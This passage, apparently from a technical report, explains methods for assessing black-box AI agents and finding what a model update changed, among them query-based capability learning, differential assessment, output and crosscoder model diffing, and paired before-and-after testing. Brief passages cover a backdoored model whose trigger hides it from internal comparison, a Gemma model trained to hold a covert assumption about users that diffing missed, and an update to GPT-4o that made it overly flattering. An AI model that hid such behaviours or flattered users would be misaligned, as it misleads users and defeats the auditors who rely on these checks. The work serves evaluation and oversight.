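6. The agent tries to get from each waypoint to the next by its own methods, and the algorithm discards any description that the result contradicts.

The effects are only provisional after step 3 because a recording shows only what changed. If a fact was already true beforehand, the recording can't show whether the capability would have made it true.

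Suppose one of the recordings shows Ganon disappearing while Link stands next to it. To determine how the fact "the monster is alive" enters the preconditions, the algorithm compares a description that requires Ganon to be alive with one that requires it to be dead. The first waypoint is a state with a living Ganon, and the second is the same state without Ganon. If the capability required Ganon to be dead, the agent could not get from the first to the second in this way. The agent succeeds, so the algorithm discards that description. In practice it can often skip this query, because a capability can't require a fact to be false if that fact was true at the start of a recorded change.

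A third description remains, in which it doesn't matter whether Ganon is alive. To test it, the algorithm would need a state where Ganon is dead but still next to Link. Ganon vanishes from the grid when Link defeats it, so the game probably never reaches such a state. If so, both remaining descriptions make the same predictions in every state the agent can reach, and the assessor can keep either one.

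The agent's planning or policy affects the description through step 6. To defeat Ganon, Link has to be facing Ganon when the agent presses E. A version that never turned Link toward Ganon would fail the query, even though it has the same five keys.

### Guarantees and their assumptions

Verma and colleagues prove four properties of the resulting set of descriptions:

- **Consistency:** every change in the recordings matches one of the capabilities.
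- **Maximal consistency:** any further precondition or effect would contradict a run that some agent, compatible with the recordings, could produce.
- **Realizability:** from every state that meets a capability's preconditions, some sequence of actions leads to a state with its effects.
- **Discovery in the limit:** as the number of random recordings grows without bound, the probability of finding every capability that the vocabulary can express approaches 1.

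Realizability requires only that a suitable sequence of actions exists, not that the agent chooses it. Two versions of an agent with the same keys in the same game therefore have the same realizable capabilities, even if one of them never defeats Ganon. The evidence that a particular version can defeat Ganon comes from its recordings and its responses to queries, so an assessor should save these along with the description.

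Discovery in the limit also doesn't set a bound on how long discovery takes. It assumes that every capability has some chance of appearing in a recording, but that chance may be tiny. If a capability appears in one recording out of 1,000, the assessor needs about 3,000 recordings for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The proofs assume that the same attempt from the same state always has the same result. If defeating Ganon worked only 90% of the time, the algorithm could wrongly infer a missing precondition from an unlucky failure. Across 20 attempts that should succeed, the chance that none fails is only 12%. The proofs also assume that the agent sees the complete state. If Ganon could hide behind a wall, Link's success might depend on what the agent had seen earlier, and no description based on the current state alone would predict it.

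A simulator lets the assessor start the agent in any state. Without one, the assessor has to wait for informative states to arise in normal use, which may never happen. The shop could build a simulator from a copy of its order system and a dummy payment service, but the resulting description of the agent would apply to the real shop only as far as the simulator behaves like the real systems.

Another assumption, local connectivity, is that the agent can get from any state to any other state that looks the same in the user's vocabulary. For example, Link facing up and Link facing left look the same, but the assumption still holds because one keystroke turns Link from one direction to the other. It would fail if every keystroke drained a battery that the vocabulary did not mention, because the agent could not get from a nearly empty battery back to a full one. The description might then include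 that Link can defeat Ganon but omit that this requires enough charge.

Finally, the vocabulary has to contain every fact that success depends on, and each description can only join its conditions with "and", so a single entry can't express that the old refund agent accepted either an order number or a name and a date. The algorithm also finds only capabilities whose effects the vocabulary can express. If the shop's vocabulary has no term for the contents of a photograph, the list will omit the ability to read receipts, even if the agent has it.

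### Four games and a user study

The experiments used the Zelda game and three others. In Cook-Me-Pasta, the player combines ingredients in the right order. In Escape, the player pushes blocks into holes to clear a path to cheese. In Snowman, the player carries three pieces to a goal one at a time and stacks them in order. For each game, Verma and colleagues tested search agents, which used the standard A* algorithm, and policy agents, which followed hand-written rules.

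In all four games, both kinds of agent needed more queries on larger grids. Policy agents needed more queries than search agents in almost every case, because the waypoints often did not fit the route their rules prescribed, so their attempts failed. But each query took policy agents less time, since search agents had to search the whole state space to respond.

These experiments measured the effort needed to obtain descriptions but didn't test their correctness, which the theorems address. None of the policies were trained, so the results don't show how well the method works on trained policies, which may fail in isolated cases that no short list of conditions captures.

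Verma and colleagues ran a user study to test whether people find such descriptions useful. They recruited 108 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and split them into two equal groups. One group read descriptions of the five keystrokes, and the other read descriptions of six capabilities that the algorithm had learned. In each of five questions, participants saw two images of the game and chose the sequence of keystrokes or capabilities that led from one to the other. An additional question contained its own answer, to identify people who were not paying attention. The analysis covered 41 participants in the keystroke group and 43 in the capability group.

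The capability group answered faster and got more answers right. The difference in average time was statistically significant for all five questions (p < 0.05). This is good evidence that the descriptions are easier to work with than a list of keys, but the comparison favoured the descriptions because some keystroke answers were more than a dozen presses long, and a capability such as "go next to Ganon" replaces many of those presses. The study also didn't test whether participants could predict when the agent would fail, which a shop that relies on the agent would most need to know.

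Before these questions, the participants chose a short summary for each description. In the capability group, everyone chose correctly for four of the six capabilities. For "go next to door", 9% chose "go next to wall", and for "pick key", 16% chose "break key". So an accurate description can still give some readers the wrong idea of what the agent does.

### Outcomes that depend on chance

Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023), in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, drop the assumption that an attempt always has the same result. In their main example, a café robot can pick up an item if its arm is empty, its battery has charge and the robot and the item are in the same place. The attempt has three possible outcomes:

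| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| The robot holds the item | 70% |
| The robot loses its charge | 20% |
| Nothing changes | 10% |

The QACE algorithm first learns the preconditions and possible outcomes, but not yet the probabilities of those outcomes. Each query contains a policy instead of a fixed plan, because the robot's next step may depend on the result of the last one. For example, the policy may be that if the robot's arm is empty, it picks up an item, and if it is holding an item, it takes that item to the dishwasher. The robot carries out the policy several times, and the algorithm compares the results with the predictions of two rival descriptions.

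Suppose the algorithm is testing whether the robot needs charge to move. In one query, the robot has charge and moves, which eliminates the description that requires an empty battery. In another, the robot has no charge and can't move, which eliminates the description that ignores the battery and leaves only the one that requires charge.

After settling the preconditions and outcomes, the algorithm estimates each outcome's probability from how often it occurred. Verma and colleagues prove that these estimates converge to the true values as the number of repetitions grows, if the vocabulary is complete and there is a state in which the assessor can tell the outcomes apart. With finitely many repetitions, the algorithm can miss rare outcomes. The café robot has a vocabulary of five predicates, and each query runs five times, which guarantees at least 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 runs of each capability.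 An outcome with a probability of 10% would almost certainly occur in 50 runs, but one with a probability of 1% would fail to appear 61% of the time. Fifty runs are therefore not enough to check for a rare but dangerous outcome, such as the robot dropping hot soup on a customer.

To measure accuracy, the researchers used the average gap between the true and the learned probabilities over a set $D$ of test transitions, where capability $c$ takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$:

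$$\delta = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(s,c,s') \in D} \left| P_{\text{true}}(s' \mid s, c) - P_{\text{learned}}(s' \mid s, c) \right|$$

The gap was close to zero for all five systems tested: the café robot, a warehouse robot, a driving agent, a first-responder robot and an elevator controller. The algorithm learned from a single problem with at most seven objects, and the test problems contained more.

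On the four systems other than the café robot, QACE was also compared with GLIB, which has the agent pursue distant goals and learns from what happens. QACE learned faster on three of the four, while GLIB was slightly ahead on the warehouse robot. QACE needed at most 4% of the samples that the better-performing version of GLIB took to reach its final accuracy. These four systems are based on problems from planning competitions, whose rules already have the form that QACE is designed to learn. The café robot is a harder test because its simulator uses continuous positions and angles.

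### Language-model agents

QACE depends on the agent to supply the names of its capabilities, so it can't discover one that nobody has named. Verma, Karia and colleagues (2023) noted in *Learning AI-System Capabilities under Stochasticity* that previous work either assumed deterministic settings or required such names. In *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025) present a method that needs neither deterministic settings nor supplied names. They applied it to several kinds of agents, including some built on language and vision-language models, and reported surprising gaps in what these agents could do.

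The assessor first makes random moves in a simulator and records which facts change. Each of these facts becomes a possible goal, which the assessor instructs the agent to achieve from various states. Conditions can now contain "or" as well as "and". In one example, a robot tries to clean a room when it has a vacuum cleaner and is either charged or at the charger. It succeeds 75% of the time, and in two thirds of those cases it uses up its charge.

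To choose its queries, the algorithm maintains two models. The pessimistic model covers only states the assessor has tested, while the optimistic model extends each observed result to every state that has not shown a different one. Suppose the refund agent has paid a customer who gave only an order number and has not paid one who gave no details at all:

| Customer gives | Observed | Pessimistic model | Optimistic model |
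|---|---|---|---|
| Order number only | paid | paid | paid |
| No details | not paid | not paid | not paid |
| Name and date only | not tested | no prediction | paid or not paid |
| All three | not tested | no prediction | paid or not paid |

The models differ on the last two rows, so the next query should test one of those rows. If the agent pays a customer who gives only a name and a date, the algorithm adds this case to the condition with an "or". It continues until time runs out or several queries in a row produce nothing new, then returns the pessimistic model. This model suits a baseline well because it distinguishes things the agent did not do when tested from things nobody tried.

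For a real refund agent, the hardest part would be choosing the vocabulary. Suppose the agent always pays polite customers and never pays rude ones, but the vocabulary has no term for politeness. If half of the test messages are rude, the model will represent payment as random, with a 50% chance. That figure would change with the mix of customers even if the agent stayed the same.

The method also assumes that the result of an attempt depends only on the goal and the state of the environment. A language-model agent that remembers earlier queries violates this assumption unless the assessor clears its memory each time or treats the memory as part of the state. The experiments used only goals that consist of a single fact. With ten facts, there are 20 such goals, since each fact can become true or false, but 59,048 if the assessor allows combinations. An agent that can achieve each of two facts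 may still be unable to achieve both at once.

Other recent methods also choose their tests adaptively but produce different kinds of results. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) selects the next capability to test from a large set and estimates a score for each, but does not state the conditions for success. *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (2026) tests whether a learned model correctly predicts the environment, not what a black-box agent can achieve in it.

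After an update, an assessor can restart the queries. Verma and colleagues mention this as an advantage of their agent interrogation algorithm over methods that only observe the agent, which would need another long period of observation. But restarting repeats all the work, which for Freecell would mean about 535 more queries, even if the update had changed only one precondition.

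## Finding which capabilities an update altered

An assessor who has kept the description of the old version can avoid most of these queries. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* presents DAAISy, an algorithm that infers the updated agent's description from the old description, a few recorded runs of the updated agent, and queries to it. This approach, called differential assessment, takes fewer queries than starting from scratch.

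As before, a description lists the preconditions and effects of each action. Both versions must have the same action names, but this is a small restriction. If an update adds an action, the assessor can enter it in the old description with no preconditions or effects, and the algorithm then treats it like any other action whose description may be out of date.

### The rover example

A battery-powered rover collects rock samples. Before an update it could take a sample with a half-full battery, and afterwards it needs a full one. The action is still called "sample rock", so mission planners who don't know about the change would send the rover on trips from which it returns with too few samples. These are the two descriptions of the action, where a dash means that the action ignores the fact or leaves it as it was:

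| Fact | Precondition, old | Precondition, new | Effect, old | Effect, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipped for rock analysis | true | true | – | – |
| Rover at the waypoint | true | true | – | – |
| Battery full | – | true | – | becomes false |
| Battery half full | true | – | becomes false | becomes true |
| Battery at reserve | – | – | becomes true | – |
| Sample taken | – | – | becomes true | becomes true |
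| Storage full | – | – | becomes true | becomes true |

Each combination of a fact, an action and a place (precondition or effect) is one entry, and its value is true, false or absent. Nayyar and colleagues measure the difference between two descriptions by the number of entries with different values:

$$\Delta(M_{\text{old}}, M_{\text{new}}) = \left| \{ \gamma \mid M_{\text{old}}(\gamma) \neq M_{\text{new}}(\gamma) \} \right|$$

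Here $\gamma$ stands for an entry. For the rover, Δ is 5: two entries for the full battery, two for the half-full battery and one for the reserve. Δ does not measure how much the update matters, since a change to a single entry could make the rover useless by adding a precondition that is never true.

One query is enough to show the difference. The assessor places the rover at the waypoint, equipped and with a half-full battery, and has it take a sample. Under the old description, the rover should get its sample and end with its battery at reserve. The updated rover completes none of the plan's steps and stays in its starting state, so the preconditions of "sample rock" must have changed. The assessor needs further queries to find out which precondition is new.

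### Marking the entries that may have changed

DAAISy first uses the recorded runs to mark entries that the update may have affected. For each step in a recording, it checks whether a fact was true before and after the action. Each pattern is compatible with only some combinations of precondition and effect:

| Before → after | Compatible combinations |
|---|---|
| true → true | must be true, unchanged; ignored, becomes true; ignored, unchanged |
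| true → false | must be true, becomes false; ignored, becomes false |
| false → true | must be false, becomes true; ignored, becomes true |
| false → false | must be false, unchanged; ignored, becomes false; ignored, unchanged |

Suppose a recording shows the updated rover taking a sample with a full battery, which leaves the battery half full. The fact "battery half full" goes from false to true, but under the old description it had to be true before the sample and would be false afterward. The facts about the full battery and the reserve also contradict the old description. The algorithm therefore singles out six entries, the precondition and effect for each of the three battery levels, which include all five that changed. The recording also shows what some of these entries should now be, since taking the sample evidently made "battery full" false and "battery half full" true.

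This recording shows a gain, because in the table the old rover could not take a sample with a full battery. (The paper's text differs slightly from its table, and has the old rover needing *at least* half a battery.) The recording contains no direct evidence that the rover has lost the ability to take a sample at half charge. In this case the algorithm would still find the loss, because the gain causes it to check the same entries.

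An update often causes only a loss. Suppose the old rover could drive over any ground and the new one can drive only over smooth ground. Every recorded drive is then over smooth ground, which the old description also allowed. More recordings of the same kind would not reveal the loss, because they contain only steps that worked, and a planner that follows the new rule never tries to cross rough ground. A gain contradicts the old description the first time the agent uses it, but it also stays hidden if the agent never does.

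Logs of language-model agents can provide more evidence of lost capabilities, because these agents often visibly fail at a task. If the refund agent replies that it can't find an order, the shop has a failure to investigate. But the shop would still have no evidence of how the agent handles kinds of requests that no customer has made since the update.

DAAISy can find losses from recordings without failed attempts if the agent always takes a shortest plan. Nayyar and colleagues define a loss as an increase in the smallest number of steps between two states, including when the second state becomes unreachable. Suppose the old description says the rover can drive from waypoint A to C across rough ground in one step, but a recording shows the new rover driving from A to B and then to C. If the rover always takes a shortest plan, the direct drive must no longer work. The algorithm compares the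 plan from the old description with the recording, finds the first action where they differ, and marks all entries for that action, here "drive".

This inference fails if the agent sometimes wastes steps, because the rover might then have passed through B for no reason. It can also miss a lost capability, because if the update removes one of two equally short routes, the recorded plans stay the same length. The comparison uses complete states, so a detour to recharge the battery counts as evidence only if the old rover could have reached the same final state, including the same charge, in fewer steps.

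Language-model agents rarely plan this well, as Opus 4.7's trial and error on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A longer run by such an agent may mean only that it chose badly, so the assessor has to use queries to look for lost capabilities.

### Resolving the marked entries

In its second stage, DAAISy treats each marked entry as unknown, with three possible values. If a recording contains the action in question, the algorithm takes the state just before it, removes the fact it is investigating, and has the agent try the action there. For example, it removes "battery full" from a state in which the rover successfully took a sample. If the attempt fails, the full battery is a precondition. If no recording contains the action, the algorithm generates a query for which the rival descriptions predict different results, as the agent interrogation algorithm does.

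Every unmarked entry keeps its old value. This saves queries, but any change the first stage misses remains as an error in the final description. Nayyar and colleagues prove that the final description is consistent with every recording and every response, but a consistent description can still contain such errors. They also argue that for any amount of drift there is a finite set of recordings with which the algorithm would find every change, but the assessor cannot know whether the recordings at hand include such a set.

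### Experiments

The researchers tested DAAISy on six standard planning problems. They used each problem's standard description as the updated agent and created old versions by randomly adding, removing or altering entries. They measured drift as the share of entries that differ between the two versions. For each problem, they gave the algorithm one ten-step recording produced by a planner that finds shortest plans.

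They compared it with the agent interrogation algorithm, which ignores the old description. With half of all entries changed, the two algorithms needed the following average numbers of queries to reach the same accuracy:

| Problem | Entries | DAAISy | From scratch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 20 | 6.5 | 15.0 | 2.3 |
| Miconic | 36 | 7.7 | 32.0 | 4.2 |
| Satellite | 50 | 9.0 | 34.0 | 3.8 |
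| Blocksworld | 52 | 11.4 | 40.0 | 3.5 |
| Termes | 134 | 27.0 | 115.0 | 4.3 |
| Rovers | 402 | 61.0 | 316.0 | 5.2 |

DAAISy needed 2.3 to 5.2 times fewer queries, and its advantage was largest on Rovers, which has the most entries. It needed even fewer queries when there was less drift, because it marked fewer entries.

However, "the same accuracy" means the accuracy that DAAISy reached, which was often well below 100%. The agent interrogation algorithm eventually gets every entry right if it continues. DAAISy's descriptions were nearly accurate for Gripper and Blocksworld with up to 40% drift. With more than 50% drift, they were at least 70% accurate on five of the six problems. Even when every entry had changed, they were at least 50% accurate on all six, which is much better than keeping the old description, since all its entries would be wrong. But a 70% accurate description of Rovers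 would still contain about 120 wrong entries, and the assessor would not know which ones.

Many of these errors probably come from the short recording. Ten steps are barely enough to include each of the nine actions in Rovers once, and an action that does not appear can be identified as possibly changed only by comparing plan lengths. More recordings would help, and the assessor can collect them with little effort if the agent is already in use.

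The researchers don't establish how much drift makes it better to start from scratch, and in practice the assessor doesn't know the amount of drift in advance. The assessor could query a random sample of unmarked entries after DAAISy has finished. If many are wrong, the old description is no longer a good starting point.

Random changes are also an imperfect substitute for real updates. A developer who changes how the rover uses its battery will probably alter several related entries at once, as in the example, and one contradiction then reveals the other altered entries.

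### What the method assumes

Like the agent interrogation algorithm, DAAISy requires that an action always has the same result in the same state. If results vary, a single chance failure can make the assessor report a lost capability when nothing has changed. Repeating each query would lower this risk, but it would also undo part of the reduction in queries.

Karia, Verma and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *Epistemic Exploration for Generalizable Planning and Learning in Non-Stationary Settings*, allowing both random outcomes and rules that keep changing. The agent itself explores a changing environment to solve its current task, whereas DAAISy helps an outside assessor examine a changed agent. Their convergence results apply only while the rules stay the same.

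The assessor must also be able to observe the complete state. Otherwise a hidden condition, such as the temperature of the rover's drill, could make the same query succeed one day and fail the next.

Descriptions of the agent from before and after an update must use the same vocabulary to be compared. If the agent gains an ability that the old vocabulary can't express, such as reading photographs, the comparison can't show it. The assessor has to extend the vocabulary first, which requires some idea of what the update might have added.

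Finally, the updated agent has to respond to queries in a simulator. The simulator must accept unusual states, since removing "battery full" from a recorded state may leave the rover with no charge level. It must also run the updated agent. If the developer updates the rover but not the simulator, the assessor will find no change and wrongly conclude that the old description is still accurate.

### Comparing the outputs of two neural networks

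Retrained neural networks usually come without a description of preconditions and effects to start from. Researchers have therefore developed model diffing, which searches for differences between two models without a list of what to look for. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compare it to version control, which lets programmers review only the lines of code that changed. They suggest that it could have flagged the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update of GPT-4o before its release, though nobody has tested this.

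The simplest approach needs only the two models' outputs. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave both models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A language model reads each pair of responses and lists the differences.
2. The software removes the models' names and groups similar differences together.
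3. The language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "uses tables to present information".
4. The software assigns the hypothesis to the model that showed the behaviour more often, and drops it if that model accounts for less than 65% of the group.

The researchers checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. For each pair of responses, a language model judge decided which response fitted the hypothesis better, or that neither did, without knowing which model had written which. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of pairs to which it applies. Its accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the judge picks the response from the model that the hypothesis names.

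One experiment compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview of a newer version. The hypothesis that the preview uses more tables applied to 57 pairs of responses (11.4%) and was right for 55 of them. A direct count confirmed the hypothesis, with the share of responses containing tables rising from 0.7% to 13.9%. The share with typeset equations also rose, from 5.2% to 11.1%. Google had not documented either change.

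Other hypotheses were much less reliable. The claim that the preview structures its responses more clearly applied to 437 pairs, but in about 131 of them the judge found the stable version's response more clearly structured. All hypotheses in this comparison were on average 63.4% accurate, while guessing would give 50%. A second method, which looks for patterns in how another model processes the responses, reached 72.3%. It tended to find smaller details, such as more frequent use of the characters that draw tables.

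Kempf and colleagues also tested the procedure on a version of Google's Gemma that some of them had helped train to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither method detected this assumption. They instead picked up shorter, more repetitive answers and more factual errors, which were real differences but side effects of the training.

To find out why, the researchers looked for prompts where the assumption could have appeared, and found only 57 among the 1,000. They collected 200 responses to each of the 57 from both models. Fewer than 7% of the responses assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. A larger search, with 513 suitable prompts, gave the same result. Yet the retrained model made the assumption when someone asked, for example, what to wear to a wedding. The assessor would have had to think of such questions in advance, which model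 diffing is meant to avoid.

The judge also made mistakes. Two responses to the same travel prompt advised modest clothing "especially for women", but the judge marked only one of them as assuming a female user. Kempf and colleagues recommend checking important hypotheses by hand. They also point out that their measures evaluate only the differences a method reports, so they can't be used to determine how many it missed.

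Most of these findings concern style rather than capability. A model that starts using tables could probably have produced them before if someone had asked. *BehaviorBox* (2025) looks directly for differences in performance. It compares the probabilities that two models assign to the words in the same texts, and groups the contexts in which one model predicts better. This can suggest where a capability has changed, but a model that predicts words better may not be better at completing tasks.

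An assessor with access to both models' token scores can also make rare differences in behaviour appear more often. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that exaggerates the difference between the two sets of scores as the model generates text. The assessor then needs fewer samples to see behaviour that the update made only slightly more likely.

### Comparing internal representations

Someone who can read both models' weights can also compare what happens inside them. As a network processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to express the activations of both models as combinations of the same features. For model $m$ and text $x$, it approximates the activations as

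$$h^{m}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{m} + b^{m}$$

Here $f_j(x)$ is the strength of feature $j$, which is the same for both models, $d_j^m$ is the direction that represents this feature in model $m$, and $b^m$ is a constant. Training keeps most strengths at zero, so each text involves only a few features, which makes it easier to work out what each feature stands for. If a feature's direction has length zero in the old model but not in the new one, the feature appears to be new.

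In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that this conclusion is often wrong. They compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B, trained only to continue text, with the version Google trained further as a chatbot. A standard crosscoder identified 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them were also present in the base model.

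The errors come from the crosscoder's training, which penalises the length of both directions to keep features sparse. Suppose a feature of strength 1 contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activations and 0.1 to the base model's, and the training minimises the squared error plus 0.3 times the length. The best length is then 0.85 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, so the feature looks exclusive to the chat model although the base model also uses it. In other cases, the crosscoder represents the same concept with one feature for the chat model and different features for the base model.

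The researchers detected both errors by measuring how well each supposedly new feature explained the base model's activations. They then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of texts and doesn't penalise length directly. Most of the features this crosscoder assigned only to the chat model passed the same test. Some responded to harmful requests, others to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's own experiences.

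To measure how much of the difference in behaviour the features captured, the researchers inserted them into the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Inserting all the features reduced the gap between the resulting word probabilities and the chat model's own by 59% over whole responses, and by 78% over the first nine tokens measured. But over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reproduce accounted for at least as much of the difference, so an assessor who studied only the features would miss much of what the training had changed.

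The method also can't show whether the chat model learned a concept or already had it and now uses it in different situations. Minder and colleagues focused on features found only in the chat model and hardly examined those found only in the base model, where one would look for losses. They studied one middle layer of small models, so the results may differ for larger ones.

Other crosscoder designs find more differences but also report more false ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken's design reserves some features for each model in advance. In an artificial test with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, it found more of the 102 than a standard crosscoder but usually raised more false alarms. They consider this tradeoff worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false one. The errors can't be counted this way for real models, because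 nobody has a list of their true differences.

Small changes are harder to find, because a crosscoder also has to account for everything else in the activations. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing designs are not sensitive enough to the subtle effects of training on a narrow task. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) studied models with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's and analysing the result worked better than a crosscoder, because the subtraction removes most of what the models share. However, according to the paper's formula, the backdoor contributes to this difference only when the text contains the trigger, so an assessor who compares internals still has to choose the right inputs.

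A further problem for assessors is that an ability may also depend on features that both versions share. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compared the small model Qwen2.5-3B before and after reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on using tools. On 100 test prompts, the retrained model named a suitable tool 19% of the time and the original model never did. The researchers then trained 48 crosscoders and replaced the original model's activations with the crosscoders' approximations. On average, the original model then named a suitable tool 6.8% of the time, without any retraining. Some of what the model needed for tool use was evidently in the shared features.

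In the retrained model, strengthening a single exclusive feature raised the tool-calling rate by 65 percentage points, but the researchers tested this on 40 prompts and have not repeated it on new ones. They also note that they measured the models' tool-calling rates under one fixed prompt and did not look for a prompt that would get the most tool calls from the original model. The original model's score of 0% is therefore weak evidence that the training created a new capability rather than making the model use one it already had.

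The shop can't use any of these internal methods, because its provider doesn't release the model's weights. It can still compare outputs, and its own saved requests suit this better than general conversations. If the comparison suggests that the new version asks for details more often, the shop can take a request that both versions handle, remove the order number, the name and the date one at a time, and run the new version several times on each variant to find out which detail it now requires.

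## Measuring a language-model agent before and after an update

Testing variants of one request can show which detail the new version requires, but not how much of the shop's work it does better or worse. To measure that, the shop has to run both versions on the same tasks and score the results.

### The procedure

Before the first run, the shop fixes:

- the tasks, for example 200 past requests with the correct outcome of each
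- the tools and permissions, connected to a copy of the order system
- the budget of tokens, turns and time for each attempt
- the number of attempts at each task
- the scoring rule, including how to score attempts that crash or break the rules

The procedure then has four steps:

1. Run both versions under these conditions, and reset the memory and the order system before each attempt.
2. Compare the results task by task.
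3. Adapt the prompt, tools and settings to the new version, using a separate set of practice tasks.
4. Run the adapted new version on the original 200 tasks and compare again.

In step 1 only the model differs, so any difference too large to be chance comes from the update. The shop also learns what to expect if it accepts the new model and changes nothing else. But the shop developed its prompt and harness with the old version, so they may suit that version better. In the 2023 dispute over GPT-4, the newer model seemed worse at programming because the test could not handle the quotation marks around its code.

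Step 4 shows what the new version can do once someone has adapted the rest of the agent to it, but it no longer isolates the model's effect. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) makes the same distinction. An assessor has to keep the harness fixed or matched to compare models, because tuning it separately for each model compares whole agents.

Suppose the old version solves 120 tasks, the new one solves 138 under the same conditions, and a week of tuning raises that to 150. Changing the model accounts for 18 of the extra tasks and tuning for 12. If a week of tuning would have raised the old version to 135, the new version solves only 15 more tasks than the old one when both are tuned. A team that didn't test the new version before tuning, and compared 120 with 150, would attribute all 30 extra tasks to the update.

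### Gains and losses on the same tasks

The totals of 120 and 138 leave open which tasks changed. The table shows one way to reach them, and a second update that leaves the total at 120:

| | First update | Second update |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions solve the task | 108 | 90 |
| Only the new version solves it (gain) | 30 | 30 |
| Only the old version solves it (loss) | 12 | 30 |
| Neither version solves it | 50 | 50 |
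| Total for the old version | 120 | 120 |
| Total for the new version | 138 | 120 |

The standard test for such data is McNemar's, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) recommends for comparing two models on the same items. It uses only the tasks on which the versions differ. If the update made no difference, gains and losses should be equally likely. With $b$ gains and $c$ losses, the statistic for the first update is

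$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(30 - 12)^2}{30 + 12} \approx 7.71$$

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006, so chance alone would rarely produce such an imbalance. An exact calculation, which is safer when there are few gains and losses, gives 0.008. If the shop had compared 60% with 69% as if the versions had taken different tests, the p-value would have been about 0.06. The improvement is 9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 15.

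The 12 losses still matter. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call such a loss a negative flip and measure its rate among the tasks the old version solved. Here the rate is 12 out of 120, or 10%. They also looked for warning signs, such as low confidence, that would predict which answers an update breaks. No sign worked best for every kind of task or every update, so the shop still has to run the tasks.

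For the second update, McNemar's statistic is 0 and the total number of tasks solved is unchanged, yet the new version fails a quarter of the tasks that the old one solved. The test can't detect such a change because it only compares the number of newly solved tasks with the number of newly failed ones.

However, the same table could arise without any update. Suppose the agent always solves 60 of the tasks, never solves 20, and has a 50% chance on each of the other 120. Two runs of the same version would each solve about 120 tasks and disagree on about 60, with 30 in each direction. The shop can check this by running the old version twice, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls a null test. If the two runs disagree on only 10 tasks, most of the 60 changes came from the update.

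Gains and losses can nearly balance in practice. Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, tested three agents on office tasks with and without added skills, which are written instructions for particular kinds of work. The model and the rest of the harness stayed the same. Across 18 comparisons, they counted 553 gains and 324 losses. In one comparison, the agent gained 45 tasks and lost 41 out of 392, so its pass rate rose by only one percentage point. They ran each task once per condition, so an unknown share of these changes is due to chance.

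Retraining has similar effects. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) reports on successive updates of a web agent, tested on 150 tasks with three attempts at each. Every update in the first stage of training improved the agent's results on 23 to 28 tasks and worsened them on 19 to 21.

### Chance and repeated attempts

One attempt per task is often too few to detect whether an update changed an agent's performance on that task. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, collected ten answers to each of 2,000 exam questions from two small models, Llama 3 and its successor Llama 3.1. The average score rose by 1.6 points, but performance reliably improved on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worsened on 10.3%. Comparing a single answer from each model at temperature 0 missed 42% of these reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it detected were not reliable.

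An agent's total score also varies from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The highest and lowest scores of identical runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the agent and its settings. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these small early differences led to different strategies. If an agent scores 2 or 3 points higher in a single run after an update, the gain may therefore be random variation.

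Pairing and repetition work best together. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows this for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one attempt per problem and no pairing, two typical models have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and adding averaging over repeated attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4. Repetition reduces only the randomness in the agent's answers, so the shop also needs enough different tasks if it wants to know about requests in general.

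Repeated attempts also show how consistent an agent is. Bjarnason and colleagues report two measures besides the average success rate: pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all $k$ succeed. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks in an average attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts, and 15.5% in all five.

An update can move the two measures in opposite directions. Suppose the old version has a 50% chance of solving each task, while the new one always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both average 50%. With five attempts per task, the old version solves 97% of tasks at least once and 3% every time, while the new version scores 50% on both measures. The shop would probably prefer the new version, because each customer's request gets one attempt. Someone worried about misuse would look at pass@k, since an attacker can keep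 trying.

### How the harness moves the result

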